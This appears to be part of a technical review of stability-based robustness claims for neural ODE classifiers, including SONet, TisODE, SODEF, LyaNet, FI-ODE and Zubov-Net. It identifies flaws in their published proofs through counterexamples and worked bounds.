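### SONet: from eigenvalues to a norm, and from a norm to a pair

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, did exactly that. (Their first author is not the Huang of *FI-ODE*.) Their network, SONet, consists of blocks with an antisymmetric coupling and a small damping factor $\gamma > 0$:

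$$\dot x = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \dot z = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z).$$

The image features set $x(0)$, and the output is $z$ at the final time $t_0$. Theorem 3.1 in the paper claims that the block is "stable in the sense of Lyapunov". The paper defines this to mean that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a radius $\epsilon$ such that any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other have outputs within $\delta$ of each other, for all $t_0 > 0$. It stresses that $\epsilon$ does not depend on $t_0$.

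The proof has three steps. Huang and colleagues first show that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part, and this is correct for any strictly increasing $\sigma$. From this they conclude that the state never gets further from the origin,

$$\|(x(t),z(t))\| \le \|(x(0),z(0))\|.$$

They then treat the theorem as proved.

The second step is false. Let $x$ and $z$ be single numbers, with $\sigma=\tanh$, $W=1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, and consider the state $(x,z) = (0.1, 1)$. The velocities there are

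$$\dot x = \tanh(-1.0001) \approx -0.762, \qquad \dot z = \tanh(0.099) \approx 0.099,$$

so half the squared norm changes at the rate

$$x\dot x + z\dot z \approx -0.076 + 0.099 = +0.023.$$

The norm is growing, although both eigenvalues of the Jacobian have real part $-0.0007$. The logarithmic norm is about 0.28 because the slopes of $\tanh$ at this state, 0.42 and 0.99, differ.

The inequality also fails from the starting points SONet uses, which exclude $(0.1, 1)$ because $z(0)$ is either $x(0)$ or zero. With $z(0)=x(0)=1$, the norm rises from 1.41 to about 1.51. With $z(0)=0$, it rises by the same amount if $x$ and $z$ are points in the plane, $W$ is a rotation by 45 degrees and $x(0)=(\sqrt2, 0)$.

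The 7% overshoot is small, and the origin is stable. The energy $E = \sum_i \ln\cosh u_i$, where $u$ is the vector of arguments of $\tanh$ in the two equations, falls at the rate $\gamma\|\tanh(u)\|^2$, so every trajectory converges to the origin. A correct proof of Lyapunov stability was therefore possible.

The third step is the more serious problem, because bounding each trajectory's distance to the origin does not establish the theorem's bound on the distance between two trajectories. Huang and colleagues motivate the theorem with an undamped linearised system, in which an orthogonal matrix maps the initial state to later states. The distance between two solutions of this system stays constant, but only because the system is linear, and the argument does not carry over to a system with the nonlinear function $\tanh$.

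What happens instead resembles two pendulums. Without damping, the two-variable system above oscillates around the origin, and wide swings take longer than narrow ones. Two trajectories with slightly different amplitudes slowly fall out of step until they are on opposite sides, however close together they started. No radius $\epsilon$ works for all $t_0$ in that case. Damping does restore a radius for bounded inputs, through the compactness theorem of Rüffer and colleagues, but the radius depends on $\gamma$. For a modest initial amplitude $r_0$, a small change to the amplitude grows by a factor of about

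$$\frac{r_0^2}{4\gamma}\, e^{-\gamma t}\left(1-e^{-2\gamma t}\right).$$

With $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, this exceeds 20 near $t = 550$, and halving $\gamma$ doubles the peak. The effect is negligible at $t = 1$ because the logarithmic norm never exceeds 0.5 when $W = 1$. The size of the weights therefore determines the sensitivity over a short integration time, and the theorem does not limit the weights.

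### TisODE: trajectories that never cross

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, start from a different property, which is that the trajectories of a neural ODE do not intersect. They propose that this makes neural ODEs "intrinsically robust", to explain why neural ODE classifiers withstood noise and attacks better than comparable convolutional networks in their experiments.

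The argument for robustness uses the standard theorem on uniqueness of solutions and considers a one-dimensional state. Let $z_1$ be the clean trajectory, with $z_2$ starting slightly below it and $z_3$ slightly above. A perturbed trajectory that starts between $z_2$ and $z_3$ cannot cross either, so at time $T$ it is still between them. Its deviation from $z_1(T)$ is therefore at most $|z_3(T)-z_2(T)|$.

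All of this is true, but none of it bounds $|z_3(T)-z_2(T)|$. The solutions of $\dot x = x$ are $x(0)e^t$, which never cross, yet every gap between them grows by a factor of $e^T$. Solutions that start at 0.99 and 1.01 are almost 3 apart at $T=5$. With two or more state variables, the argument fails even earlier, because trajectories can wind around each other and two neighbouring ones no longer enclose anything.

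*Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022), on outlining organs in medical scans, nevertheless repeats this explanation as a reason to expect robustness. The explanation also does little to distinguish neural ODEs from the networks that Yan and colleagues compared them with, because a scalar residual layer $z + f(z)$ also preserves the order of its inputs if the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is below 1.

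Yan and colleagues did know the pairwise bound from Grönwall's inequality, but set it aside because the Lipschitz constant is hard to control directly. Their alternative is TisODE, the time-invariant steady neural ODE. It removes the explicit dependence on time from the vector field and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{ss} = \sum_i \left\| \int_T^{2T} |f(z_i(t))|\,dt \right\|.$$

The sum runs over the training samples, and the absolute value applies to each entry. The penalty is small when each trajectory has nearly come to rest by time $T$.

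To justify this, Yan and colleagues consider a perturbed starting point that lies on the clean trajectory, at $z_1(T')$ for some small $T'$. Because the equation is time-invariant, the perturbed trajectory runs ahead of the clean one by $T'$. Its output is therefore $z_1(T+T')$, and the integral bounds the distance between that output and $z_1(T)$. They conclude that the outputs of all such points stay near $z_1(T)$, and "consequently, the model is robust".

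But these points form a single curve through the clean features. In a 64-dimensional feature space, an attacker can also perturb the features in 63 other directions, which the argument does not cover. For example, in the saddle $\dot x = x$, $\dot y = -y$ with $T=5$, a clean input at $(0,1)$ has a penalty of only 0.0067 because its trajectory moves down the $y$-axis toward the origin. A perturbation in $x$ grows 148-fold over the same time.

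Training may correct some of this, independently of the theory. Yan and colleagues trained TisODE on clean images together with copies containing Gaussian noise. A copy that the noise moves by 0.01 in $x$ adds over 200 to the penalty, so training strongly favours removing the saddle. A small penalty on many noisy copies shows that nearby trajectories have all come to rest, but they could have done so in different places, as in the bistable example $\dot x = x - x^3$.

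### SODEF: a stable equilibrium for each clean input

Kang and colleagues rejected both parts of the TisODE argument. They say in their abstract that their own design, SODEF, guarantees that the solution for a slightly perturbed input converges to the same solution as the solution for the unperturbed input.

Their counterexample to TisODE is the identity map. If $f = 0$, no trajectories cross and the steady-state penalty is zero, yet they call the model "not robust to input perturbations". They are right that such a layer adds no protection, but its growth factor is exactly 1, so it doesn't amplify perturbations either. Many trained flows have a larger growth factor. With this layer, the network is as robust as its feature extractor and output layer make it. They also write that $f = 0$ has no Lyapunov-stable equilibrium, which is true only under their own definition. In the textbook sense,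 every state of this system is a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium because nothing moves. The saddle is a more damaging counterexample to TisODE.

SODEF's theory relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem. If the Jacobian at an equilibrium has no eigenvalue with zero real part, then in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium a continuous change of coordinates, with a continuous inverse, turns the nonlinear flow into the flow of its linearisation. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the linearised flow decays to zero, so nearby trajectories converge to the equilibrium. Kang and colleagues apply this with the clean features $z(0)$ as the equilibrium. There is then some $\delta > 0$ such that every perturbed start within $\delta$ of $z(0)$ converges to $z(0)$, and for "large enough $T$" the perturbation has little effect on the output.

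This argument is better than it may look because, if the clean features sit exactly at an equilibrium, the clean trajectory stays there. The perturbed trajectory's distance to the equilibrium is then also its distance to the clean trajectory, so stability of the equilibrium bounds the distance between the two trajectories, which it doesn't do in general. The argument leaves open the sizes of $\delta$ and $T$, and whether clean features can sit at equilibria at all.

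The Jacobian at the equilibrium cannot determine $\delta$. The system $\dot x = -x + x^2/\delta$ has an equilibrium at 0 with Jacobian $-1$ for every $\delta$, but only trajectories that start below $\delta$ converge to it, so if $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a perturbation of one millionth is too large. The eigenvalues also don't determine how large $T$ must be, as the linear system with a corner entry of 100 showed. Kang and colleagues concede in an appendix that an exact perturbation bound is hard to derive because it depends on the dataset and the model's parameters, and they turn to experiments instead.

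#### Not every input can be an equilibrium

For any finite set of feature points and any choice of a matrix for each, there is a smooth vector field that is zero at those points and has those matrices as its Jacobians there. Every training image could therefore have its own stable equilibrium.

No continuous $f$, however, can make almost all test-image features stable equilibria if their distribution has a density on some open set (Lemma 3). If $f$ is zero at almost every point of an open set, it is zero throughout the set by continuity. Its Jacobian is then also zero there, so the eigenvalues cannot be negative. Intuitively, points near a stable equilibrium move towards it, so they cannot be equilibria themselves. Features on a curve have no density, but they also cannot all be stable equilibria. If every point of the curve is an equilibrium, the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue along the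 curve, and perturbations in that direction do not shrink.

Kang and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. At the clean features, they require a small velocity and a Jacobian in which each diagonal entry is negative and exceeds, in absolute value, the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In Theorem 4 they prove that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ on the velocity, some function meets these constraints and has at least one stable equilibrium among the features of each class.

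In their proof, they choose a point $z_l$ within each class $l$ and set $f(z) = -\beta(z-z_l)$, with $\beta$ small enough to keep the velocity below $\epsilon$. If the features are 5 units from $z_l$ on average and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta$ must be below 0.02. At $T = 5$, a typical setting in their experiments, this flow leaves more than 90% of any perturbation. A smaller $\epsilon$ brings the flow even closer to the identity map that they criticise. The theorem shows that the constraints are compatible, but not that a function satisfying them is robust.

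#### Constraints on averages

The constraints also apply only to averages over the data. Suppose 90% of the features in the bistable system $\dot x = x - x^3$ are at $\pm1$ and the other 10% are at 0. All of them are at rest, the average Jacobian is $-1.7$, and a one-dimensional system has no off-diagonal entries for the diagonal to outweigh. The system therefore meets all three constraints exactly, even though 10% of the inputs are on the decision boundary, where the flow magnifies perturbations by $e^T$.

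The loss that Kang and colleagues actually minimise differs from the constraints. For each training image with Jacobian $J$ at $z(0)$, it includes

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\Big)\Big),$$

each with a small weight. This treats images separately, which is an improvement, but adds up the rows, so one very negative row can make up for a bad one. With two state variables and $J = \mathrm{diag}(-10, 1)$, the two terms are $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-11}$, practically zero, although the second coordinate grows like $e^t$. The second term even rewards the entry $+1$ for its size, because it uses the absolute value.

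#### What the regulariser promotes

Kang and colleagues use row dominance to control eigenvalues with little computation. By the Levy–Desplanques theorem, a matrix has only eigenvalues with negative real parts if each diagonal entry is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. The same condition makes the infinity-norm logarithmic norm $\mu_\infty(J)$ negative, a stronger property that they do not claim. The regulariser therefore promotes local contraction, the property of pairs of trajectories that the equilibrium argument lacks.

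It would take only a little more to turn this into a certificate. Suppose $\mu_\infty(J) \le -c$ for some $c>0$ at every state within infinity-norm distance $\rho$ of the clean features $z(0)$, and suppose the initial velocity satisfies $\|f(z(0))\|_\infty \le c\rho$. The clean trajectory then stays inside this region, and so does every trajectory that starts in it. Any perturbation of the features up to size $\rho$ therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{cT}$:

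$$\|\tilde z(T) - z(T)\|_\infty \le e^{-cT}\,\|\tilde z(0)-z(0)\|_\infty.$$

With $c = 1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $T=5$, a perturbation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.0034. The clean features only have to move slowly enough, not be an equilibrium, so Lemma 3 does not rule this out. The small-velocity constraint is useful here because it keeps the trajectory within the region.

Kang and colleagues give no evidence that $c$ and $\rho$ are large enough to be useful. SODEF's training loss uses the Jacobian only at the clean features, not in a region around them. The paper plots eigenvalues of the Jacobian at $z(0)$. With the regulariser, they all have negative real parts, while many from an ordinary neural ODE do not. The paper does not report $\mu_\infty$, which would have been easier to compute than the eigenvalues.

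One variant in the paper's appendix does have a global pairwise guarantee. It replaces the vector field with the linear function $f(z) = -CC^\top z$ on ten features, where $C$ is a trainable matrix, and the paper calls this system asymptotically stable if $C$ has full rank. Because $CC^\top$ is symmetric, its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is also the contraction rate, so the Euclidean distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{\lambda T}$ over time $T$. But this variant has a single equilibrium at zero for all ten classes, so it cannot work in the way the main theory describes.

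### Stable neural flows: energy falls, but distances may not

Massaroli and colleagues claim that their model is robust because its energy minima are stable. Their proof uses the learned energy $\varepsilon(u,x)$ as a Lyapunov function, because it falls at the rate $\|\partial_x\varepsilon\|^2$ along any trajectory. But the energy is a function of one state, so two neighbouring trajectories can separate even while the energy falls along both. This happens on a ridge between two valleys of the energy.

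This model is a downhill flow, so its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, which is symmetric. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue is therefore its logarithmic norm, and the eigenvalue test at every state, which failed for residual networks, is a valid pairwise test here. The missing condition is that the curvature of the energy is at least $m > 0$ in every direction at every state, which makes the flow contract at rate $m$. Massaroli and colleagues require positive curvature only at the minima. An energy with several minima cannot satisfy the stronger condition, because a contracting flow has at most one equilibrium.

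The image also enters the energy in their general model, so every image may have a landscape of its own, with one valley each. Let $\ell$ bound how fast the downhill direction changes with the image $u$, and let $L_h$ be the Lipschitz constant of the input layer that sets the initial state. If the curvature is at least $m$ for all images, the output changes by at most

$$\left(e^{-mT}L_h + \frac{\ell}{m}\left(1-e^{-mT}\right)\right)\|\epsilon\|$$

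for an image perturbation $\epsilon$. A network that is convex in $x$, plus a small quadratic term, would guarantee the curvature by design. Their stability proposition neither requires such a network nor limits $\ell$.

### When all classes share one equilibrium

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), by contrast, argue in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* that plain Lyapunov stability is not enough for robustness. Three of the four SODEF authors worked on the paper. It studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as articles linked by citations, by letting neighbouring nodes exchange features according to a differential equation.

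The argument assumes a flow with a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory. The features of all nodes then converge to the same point, whatever their class, so eventually they no longer distinguish the classes. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is why SODEF needs its fixed output layer, which pushes the equilibria of different classes apart.

Their example is the linear system $\dot x_1 = -x_1$, $\dot x_2 = -5x_2$. Points on the upper half of the vertical axis belong to class 1, and a straight line separates them from class 2. A class 1 point $(0,a)$ moved sideways by a small $\epsilon$ reaches $(\epsilon e^{-t},\, ae^{-5t})$ at time $t$. Both coordinates shrink, but the second shrinks much faster, so the trajectory approaches the origin almost parallel to the horizontal axis and ends up on the wrong side of the line.

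Suppose the boundary is $x_2 = x_1$ and $a=1$. Without the flow, a sideways push must exceed 1 to change the label. After the flow runs until $t=1$, a push of 0.019 is enough.

This example shows more than Zhao and colleagues say, because the system is contracting as well as Lyapunov stable. It contracts in the Euclidean norm at rate 1, with no overshoot, so it has every pairwise property in this literature. By $t=1$ the sideways perturbation has shrunk to 37% of its original size, but the margin has shrunk to 0.7%. Their main example, the graph network GRAND, follows $\dot X = (A-\alpha I)X$, where the matrix $A$ averages over neighbouring nodes. If $A$ is constant and its rows sum to 1, $\mu_\infty = 1-\alpha$, so the network also contracts when $\alpha > 1$. The objection is therefore about margins, and it applies to contracting flows as much as to flows that only have a stable equilibrium.

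Zhao and colleagues overstate the example when they write that the perturbed point is eventually misclassified "for any linear classifier". If the decision boundary is the horizontal axis, a horizontal perturbation never changes the label. A linear layer trained on the state at a fixed time $T$ can also compensate for the uneven shrinking by tilting its boundary. The boundary $x_2 = e^{-4T}x_1$, for instance, restores the original safe distance of 1. The example is convincing for a fixed output layer or for very long integration times, but it does not show that every classifier with one equilibrium is fragile.

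Attackers of graph networks can also add or delete links, which changes the vector field rather than the initial state. Zhao and colleagues connect this to structural stability, which means that small changes to the equation do not alter its qualitative behaviour. A flow with one global attractor may well be structurally stable, but the classes still merge, so they conclude that having both kinds of stability may not help.

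Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, cite the paper as having shown that "naive Lyapunov stability is insufficient for multi-class robustness". They also criticize SODEF, arguing that treating each clean sample as its own equilibrium ignores the larger basin of its class. A perturbed input needs to reach the right class's region but need not return to the exact point it came from.

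Zhao and colleagues propose a Hamiltonian flow as the remedy. It conserves a learned energy, which prevents the features of different classes from all collapsing to one point. A Hamiltonian flow preserves volume and therefore has no attractors, although Luo and colleagues describe this method as defining attractors through the energy. Energy is also conserved along each trajectory separately, so two nodes with slightly different energies can drift out of step, as SONet's oscillators do when undamped.

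## Published proofs that bound a disturbance or the distance to a basin boundary

A classifier can keep its label under attack even if the clean and perturbed trajectories never approach each other. The perturbed trajectory only has to stay among the states that receive the correct label. The best argument for Lyapunov methods is that this condition is weaker than contraction and can certify much larger perturbations.

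For the bistable equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ with input 0.3 and $T=5$, the output is about 1, and the exponential bound guarantees its sign only for perturbations below $e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$. But the velocity is zero at the boundary point $x=0$, so no trajectory can cross it. The sign is therefore guaranteed for all perturbations below 0.3, which is the exact robustness radius.

A closed set is *forward invariant*, meaning that no trajectory leaves it, if the velocity everywhere on its boundary points inwards or along the boundary (Nagumo's theorem, 1942).

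### LyaNet: the loss as a Lyapunov function

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues use the classification loss as the Lyapunov function. For an image $x$ with label $y$, $V_y(\eta)$ is the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the output layer gives the correct class in state $\eta$. The equation runs from time 0 to time 1, and training penalises violations of the decay condition

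$$\frac{\partial V_y}{\partial \eta}^{\!\top} f(\eta,x,t) \le -\kappa\, V_y(\eta).$$

If this holds along a trajectory, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ means that $p_y$ exceeds one half, so $y$ is the most probable class and the predicted label is correct.

Theorem 3 guarantees the correct label for every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

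$$\delta \le \log 2 - \frac{L\epsilon}{\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\kappa}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is an upper bound on $e^{-\kappa}V_y(\eta(0))$. The proof in Appendix A.4 has three steps.

1. Replacing $x$ by the perturbed image changes the rate of $V_y$ by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the product of the Lipschitz constants of $V_y$ and $f$. Along the perturbed trajectory, therefore, $\dot V_y \le -\kappa V_y + L\epsilon$.
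2. Comparison with the linear equation $\dot\gamma = -\kappa\gamma + L\epsilon$ gives $V_y(\eta(1)) \le e^{-\kappa}V_y(\eta(0)) + \frac{L\epsilon}{\kappa}(1-e^{-\kappa})$.
3. The label is safe if the right-hand side is at most $\log 2$.

This is an input-to-state stability argument with a gain of at most $L/\kappa$. The disturbance is only the attacker's change to the image, and the proof doesn't need a second trajectory.

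With $\kappa=1$, $L=10$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem certifies $\epsilon \le 0.593/6.32 \approx 0.094$. However, these values require an initial loss of at most 0.27, which means the correct class must have a probability of at least 0.76 before the equation runs. The trained models all start at $\eta = 0$, so they can give that initial probability to at most one class. If ten classes start with equal scores, the initial loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, and $\delta$ is at least 0.85 at $\kappa = 1$. This exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the theorem certifies nothing. With equal starting scores, a certificate requires $\kappa > 1.2$ for ten classes and $\kappa > 1.9$ for a hundred. For ten classes at $\kappa = 3.2$, with $L$ still 10, the radius would be 0.20.

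Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues describe $\delta$ as the model's ordinary cross-entropy loss, which would give more accurate models stronger guarantees. The proof does not support this reading, because its bound for the perturbed image depends on the initial loss and the guaranteed rate $\kappa$. A final loss of 0.01 on the clean image does not by itself tighten that bound.

Two smaller gaps are easy to repair. The theorem covers models in which the image also sets the initial state, but the proof uses the clean image's initial loss for the perturbed trajectory. A correct version would add $e^{-\kappa}$ times the change in that loss, a term that is zero for the trained models. According to a footnote, the choice of norm is arbitrary because all norms are equivalent in finite dimensions, but they are equivalent only up to constant factors. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image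 by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of Euclidean length $55\epsilon$, so a Lipschitz constant measured in the Euclidean norm could make the radius 55 times too large.

#### Raising κ also raises L

$L$ cannot stay fixed as $\kappa$ increases without limit. If it did, the certified radius would keep growing until the certified neighbourhoods of two images with different labels overlapped, which is impossible.

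The two-class case shows how $L$ must grow. Let both classes have probability one half at the common initial state. A change of state that lowers one class's loss there raises the other's at the same rate. The decay condition for an image $x_a$ of class $a$ requires $\dot V_a \le -\kappa\log 2$. For an image $x_b$ of class $b$ it requires $\dot V_b \le -\kappa \log 2$, and hence $\dot V_a \ge \kappa\log 2$. Swapping one image for the other thus changes $\dot V_a$ by at least $2\kappa\log 2$, so

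$$L \ge \frac{2\kappa\log 2}{\|x_a - x_b\|}.$$

Since $\delta \ge e^{-\kappa}\log 2$, the theorem's radius is at most $\kappa \log 2/L$, which for any $\kappa$ is no more than half the distance between the two images. A defence has to keep the ratio $L/\kappa$ small. LyaNet's training encourages a given $\kappa$ but does not limit $L$. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues mention that a larger $\kappa$ requires larger velocities, but only as a difficulty for training.

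#### Where the decay condition has to hold

The first step of the proof uses the decay condition with the clean image $x$ at states on the perturbed trajectory, which are generally not on the clean trajectory. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues define the Lyapunov loss as an integral along the clean trajectory only. In their Theorem 2, they conclude that the condition holds throughout the state space if the loss is zero, but the proof of that theorem establishes the condition only along the trajectories of training images.

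One of their two training algorithms addresses this in practice by sampling states from a large region, and they found 500 samples enough to approximate the integral for a 100-dimensional state. The other uses only states on computed trajectories. Neither algorithm proves that the condition holds between the sampled states or for test images, and the paper reports no verified $\kappa$, no value of $L$ and no certified radius.

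If the decay condition is violated at the perturbed states and the best available bound there is $\dot V_y \le -\kappa V_y + c$, then $c$ adds to $L\epsilon$. In the example with $L=10$, a violation of $c = 1$ has the same effect on the bound as a perturbation of 0.1, which is more than the certified radius.

#### Lemma 1 is false, but Theorem 3 does not need it

Lemma 1 states that $V_y$ is comparable to the distance from some best state $\eta^*$:

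$$a\,\|\eta-\eta^*\| \le V_y(\eta) \le b\,\|\eta-\eta^*\| \quad\text{with } a,b>0.$$

Cross-entropy reaches zero only at infinity, so the theory uses a truncated version, $\max\{0, -\log p_y - \gamma\}$ with a tiny $\gamma$. If the state space includes states where $-\log p_y$ is below $\gamma$, the truncated loss is zero on a region around them, and the lower bound fails. If $-\log p_y$ exceeds $\gamma$ everywhere, $V_y$ is positive even at $\eta^*$, and the upper bound fails. Both bounds could hold only if the truncated loss were zero at exactly one point of the state space.

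The published proof incorrectly bounds the norm of the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, in terms of $\|\eta - \eta^*\|$. The claimed upper bound is zero at $\eta^*$, but the norm is never zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

Lemma 1 would be needed to show that the state converges to a particular point. The proof of Theorem 3 uses only the decay of $V_y$, its Lipschitz constant and the threshold $\log 2$, so it survives without the lemma. (Strictly, truncation lowers the threshold from $\log 2$ to $\log 2 - \gamma$, a negligible change.)

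### FI-ODE: checking the boundary of the correct region

Huang and colleagues keep the idea of a Lyapunov function but check the condition only where a trajectory could leave the correct region. On their probability-vector states, the function for class $y$ is

$$V_y(\eta) = 1 - \left(\eta_y - \max_{i\ne y}\eta_i\right).$$

It is zero when class $y$ has probability 1, and it equals 1 exactly on the decision boundary. If the perturbation has Euclidean size at most $\bar\epsilon$, their Theorem 3 requires

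$$\frac{\partial V_y}{\partial\eta}^{\!\top} f(\eta,x) \le -\bar\epsilon\, L_V L_f \qquad\text{at every boundary state } \eta,$$

where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V_y$ and $L_f$ that of $f$ with respect to the image. A perturbation can change the left-hand side by at most $\bar\epsilon L_V L_f$, so the perturbed velocity still does not point outwards, and Nagumo's theorem applies. The first step is the same as in LyaNet's proof. But the condition says nothing about the interior, where trajectories may separate or even move back towards the boundary, and the integration time does not appear.

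Every image starts at the uniform vector $(1/n,\dots,1/n)$, which lies on the boundaries of all $n$ regions. The initial velocity must therefore have a larger component for the correct class than for each other class.

#### From sampled states to a certificate

Huang and colleagues sample boundary states whose entries are multiples of $1/N$ and prove that every boundary state is within $1/N$ of a sample in each entry. To cover the states between samples, they bound how much the condition can change there, using either a Lipschitz constant or CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed linear bounds on a network's output.

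The vector field is built from orthogonal layers, which do not increase distances, with $L_V = \sqrt2$ and $L_f = 1$. For $\bar\epsilon = 0.141$, $V_y$ must then decrease at a rate of at least 0.2. With ten classes, a boundary state can be up to $\sqrt{10}/N$ from the nearest sample, which adds about $4.5/N$ to the required rate if the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state is also 1. The required rate is then 0.42 for $N=20$ and 0.31 for $N=40$.

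With Lipschitz bounds, denser sampling increased the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified from zero at $N=20$ to 27.40% at $N=30$ and 33.46% at $N=40$. The number of samples rose from 367,000 to 41.3 million. CROWN's tighter bounds raised the share to 42.27%, but took 240 seconds instead of 2.8.

The method that needs less compute may contain an error. The vector field ends with a projection that keeps the state a probability vector by requiring $f_i \ge -\alpha(\eta_i)$, where $\alpha$ has a slope of about 2. Wherever this constraint is active, $f_i$ changes about twice as fast as $\eta_i$, so the Lipschitz constant with respect to the state cannot be 1, as Huang and colleagues assume. The 42.27% does not depend on this assumption, because they derive separate bounds for the projection when they use CROWN.

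#### Certified results

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the method proves that the predicted label stays correct under every perturbation up to the stated Euclidean size. MNIST is a dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
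| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

Huang and colleagues compare these results with results for monotone equilibrium networks, which compute their output as a fixed point. An earlier method based on Lipschitz constants certified 83.09% and 50.56% on MNIST and less than 7.37% on CIFAR-10. Another method certified 99% at size 0.1 on MNIST, higher than FI-ODE, but it required so much computation that Huang and colleagues report its result for only 100 images.

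The perturbations are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.141 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.0025, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

In their ablations on CIFAR-10, a neural ODE without Lyapunov training reached a certified accuracy of 16.81%, and LyaNet's training with a restricted Lipschitz constant reached 41.43%. Concentrating the training samples on the relevant states added less than a percentage point. Without the Lipschitz restriction, accuracy under attack was higher, at 74.81%, but certified accuracy was zero. As in LyaNet's theorem, decay helps certification only if the vector field's sensitivity to the image is small in comparison.

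#### Control systems and larger state spaces

Huang and colleagues developed the method mainly for control. They trained a neural controller for a Segway with a three-dimensional state and certified that it stays within a safe set when each physical parameter is off by up to 2%. The proof took 55 minutes, compared with three seconds for exact parameters. One variant kept 97.8% of trajectories in the safe set when an attacker chose the parameters and starting states, but it lacked the robust certificate.

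The number of boundary samples grows steeply with the dimension. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, avoid sampling by using sets with flat faces. They compute guaranteed bounds on the velocity over each face, then check the signs of one vector to confirm that no face moves outwards. Their method scaled to more than 50 states. FI-ODE's decision regions also have flat faces, so the idea could carry over to classification, but Harapanahalli and Coogan tested only controllers. Bounds over a whole face might also be too loose for an image classifier.

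### Zubov-Net: basins as decision regions

LyaNet and FI-ODE feed the image into the vector field. *Zubov-Net* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) instead uses the image to set the initial state $h(0) = \phi(x)$ and gives each class its own equilibrium $c_i$. It uses each equilibrium's whole region of attraction as the decision region for its class, whereas SODEF tries to make every clean input an equilibrium.

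The theory comes from a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. A set $D$ is exactly the region of attraction of $c$ if there is a suitable continuous function $W$ that is zero at $c$, positive elsewhere in $D$, tends to 1 at the boundary of $D$ and satisfies

$$\dot W(h) = -\Phi(h)\,(1-W(h)) \quad\text{in } D,$$

where $\Phi$ is positive everywhere except at $c$. The trajectory moves towards smaller values of $W$, and the rate fades to zero at the boundary.

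Luo and colleagues learn a strongly convex function $V_i$ for each class, which is zero at $c_i$, and set $W_i = 1-\exp(-V_i)$. The prescribed region for class $i$ is $D_i = \{h : W_i(h) < 1\}$. A consistency loss measures the largest squared violation of Zubov's equation in each region. This loss is zero exactly when the prescribed regions match the true regions of attraction (Proposition 3). In that case, the regions of different classes do not overlap (Proposition 4).

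The paper's 2026 revision derives a certified radius from these results:

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{1-W_y(h(0))}{L_\phi L_W},$$

where $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and $W_y$. A perturbation smaller than $\epsilon^*$ raises $W_y$ at the start by less than $1-W_y(h(0))$. The perturbed state is therefore still in $D_y$, and the trajectory converges to $c_y$. This is the region argument in its simplest form, with the distance to the basin boundary measured by $W_y$.

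#### The zero-loss premise cannot hold

The radius depends on the consistency loss being zero. With the functions that Luo and colleagues use, the loss cannot be zero when there are two or more classes.

1. $V_i$ is the output of a network plus a multiple of $\|h-c_i\|^2$, so it is finite at every state. Hence $\exp(-V_i) > 0$ and $W_i < 1$ everywhere.
2. Each prescribed region $D_i$ is therefore the whole state space, and any two regions overlap completely. By Proposition 4, the loss cannot be zero.
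3. A direct check confirms this. Suppose the loss is zero and start a trajectory at $c_1$. Since $W_1$ is zero there and must not rise, the state has to stay at $c_1$. But $W_2$ must fall at every state except $c_2$, so the state has to move.

So the premise of Proposition 4 never holds, and the proposition is only vacuously true. The proof in the appendix itself uses the fact that $W_i$ tends to 1 as the state goes to infinity, which puts the edge of every region at infinity.

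Unlike the theory, the implementation sets $\Phi$ to the squared distance to the nearest equilibrium, so $\Phi$ is zero at $c_1$ and the third step no longer applies. Zero loss is still impossible. Zubov's equation becomes $\dot V_i = -\Phi$ for every class, so at zero loss, trajectories near $c_1$ would converge to it and $V_2$ would decrease along all of them. That would make $c_1$ a local minimum of $V_2$, but $V_2$ is strongly convex and its only minimum is at $c_2$.

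Because $W_j(h(0)) < 1$ for every class $j$, the radius formula gives a positive radius for every wrong label as well as the right one. Its conclusion, that the final state lies in $D_j$, is true for perturbations of any size because $D_j$ contains every state.

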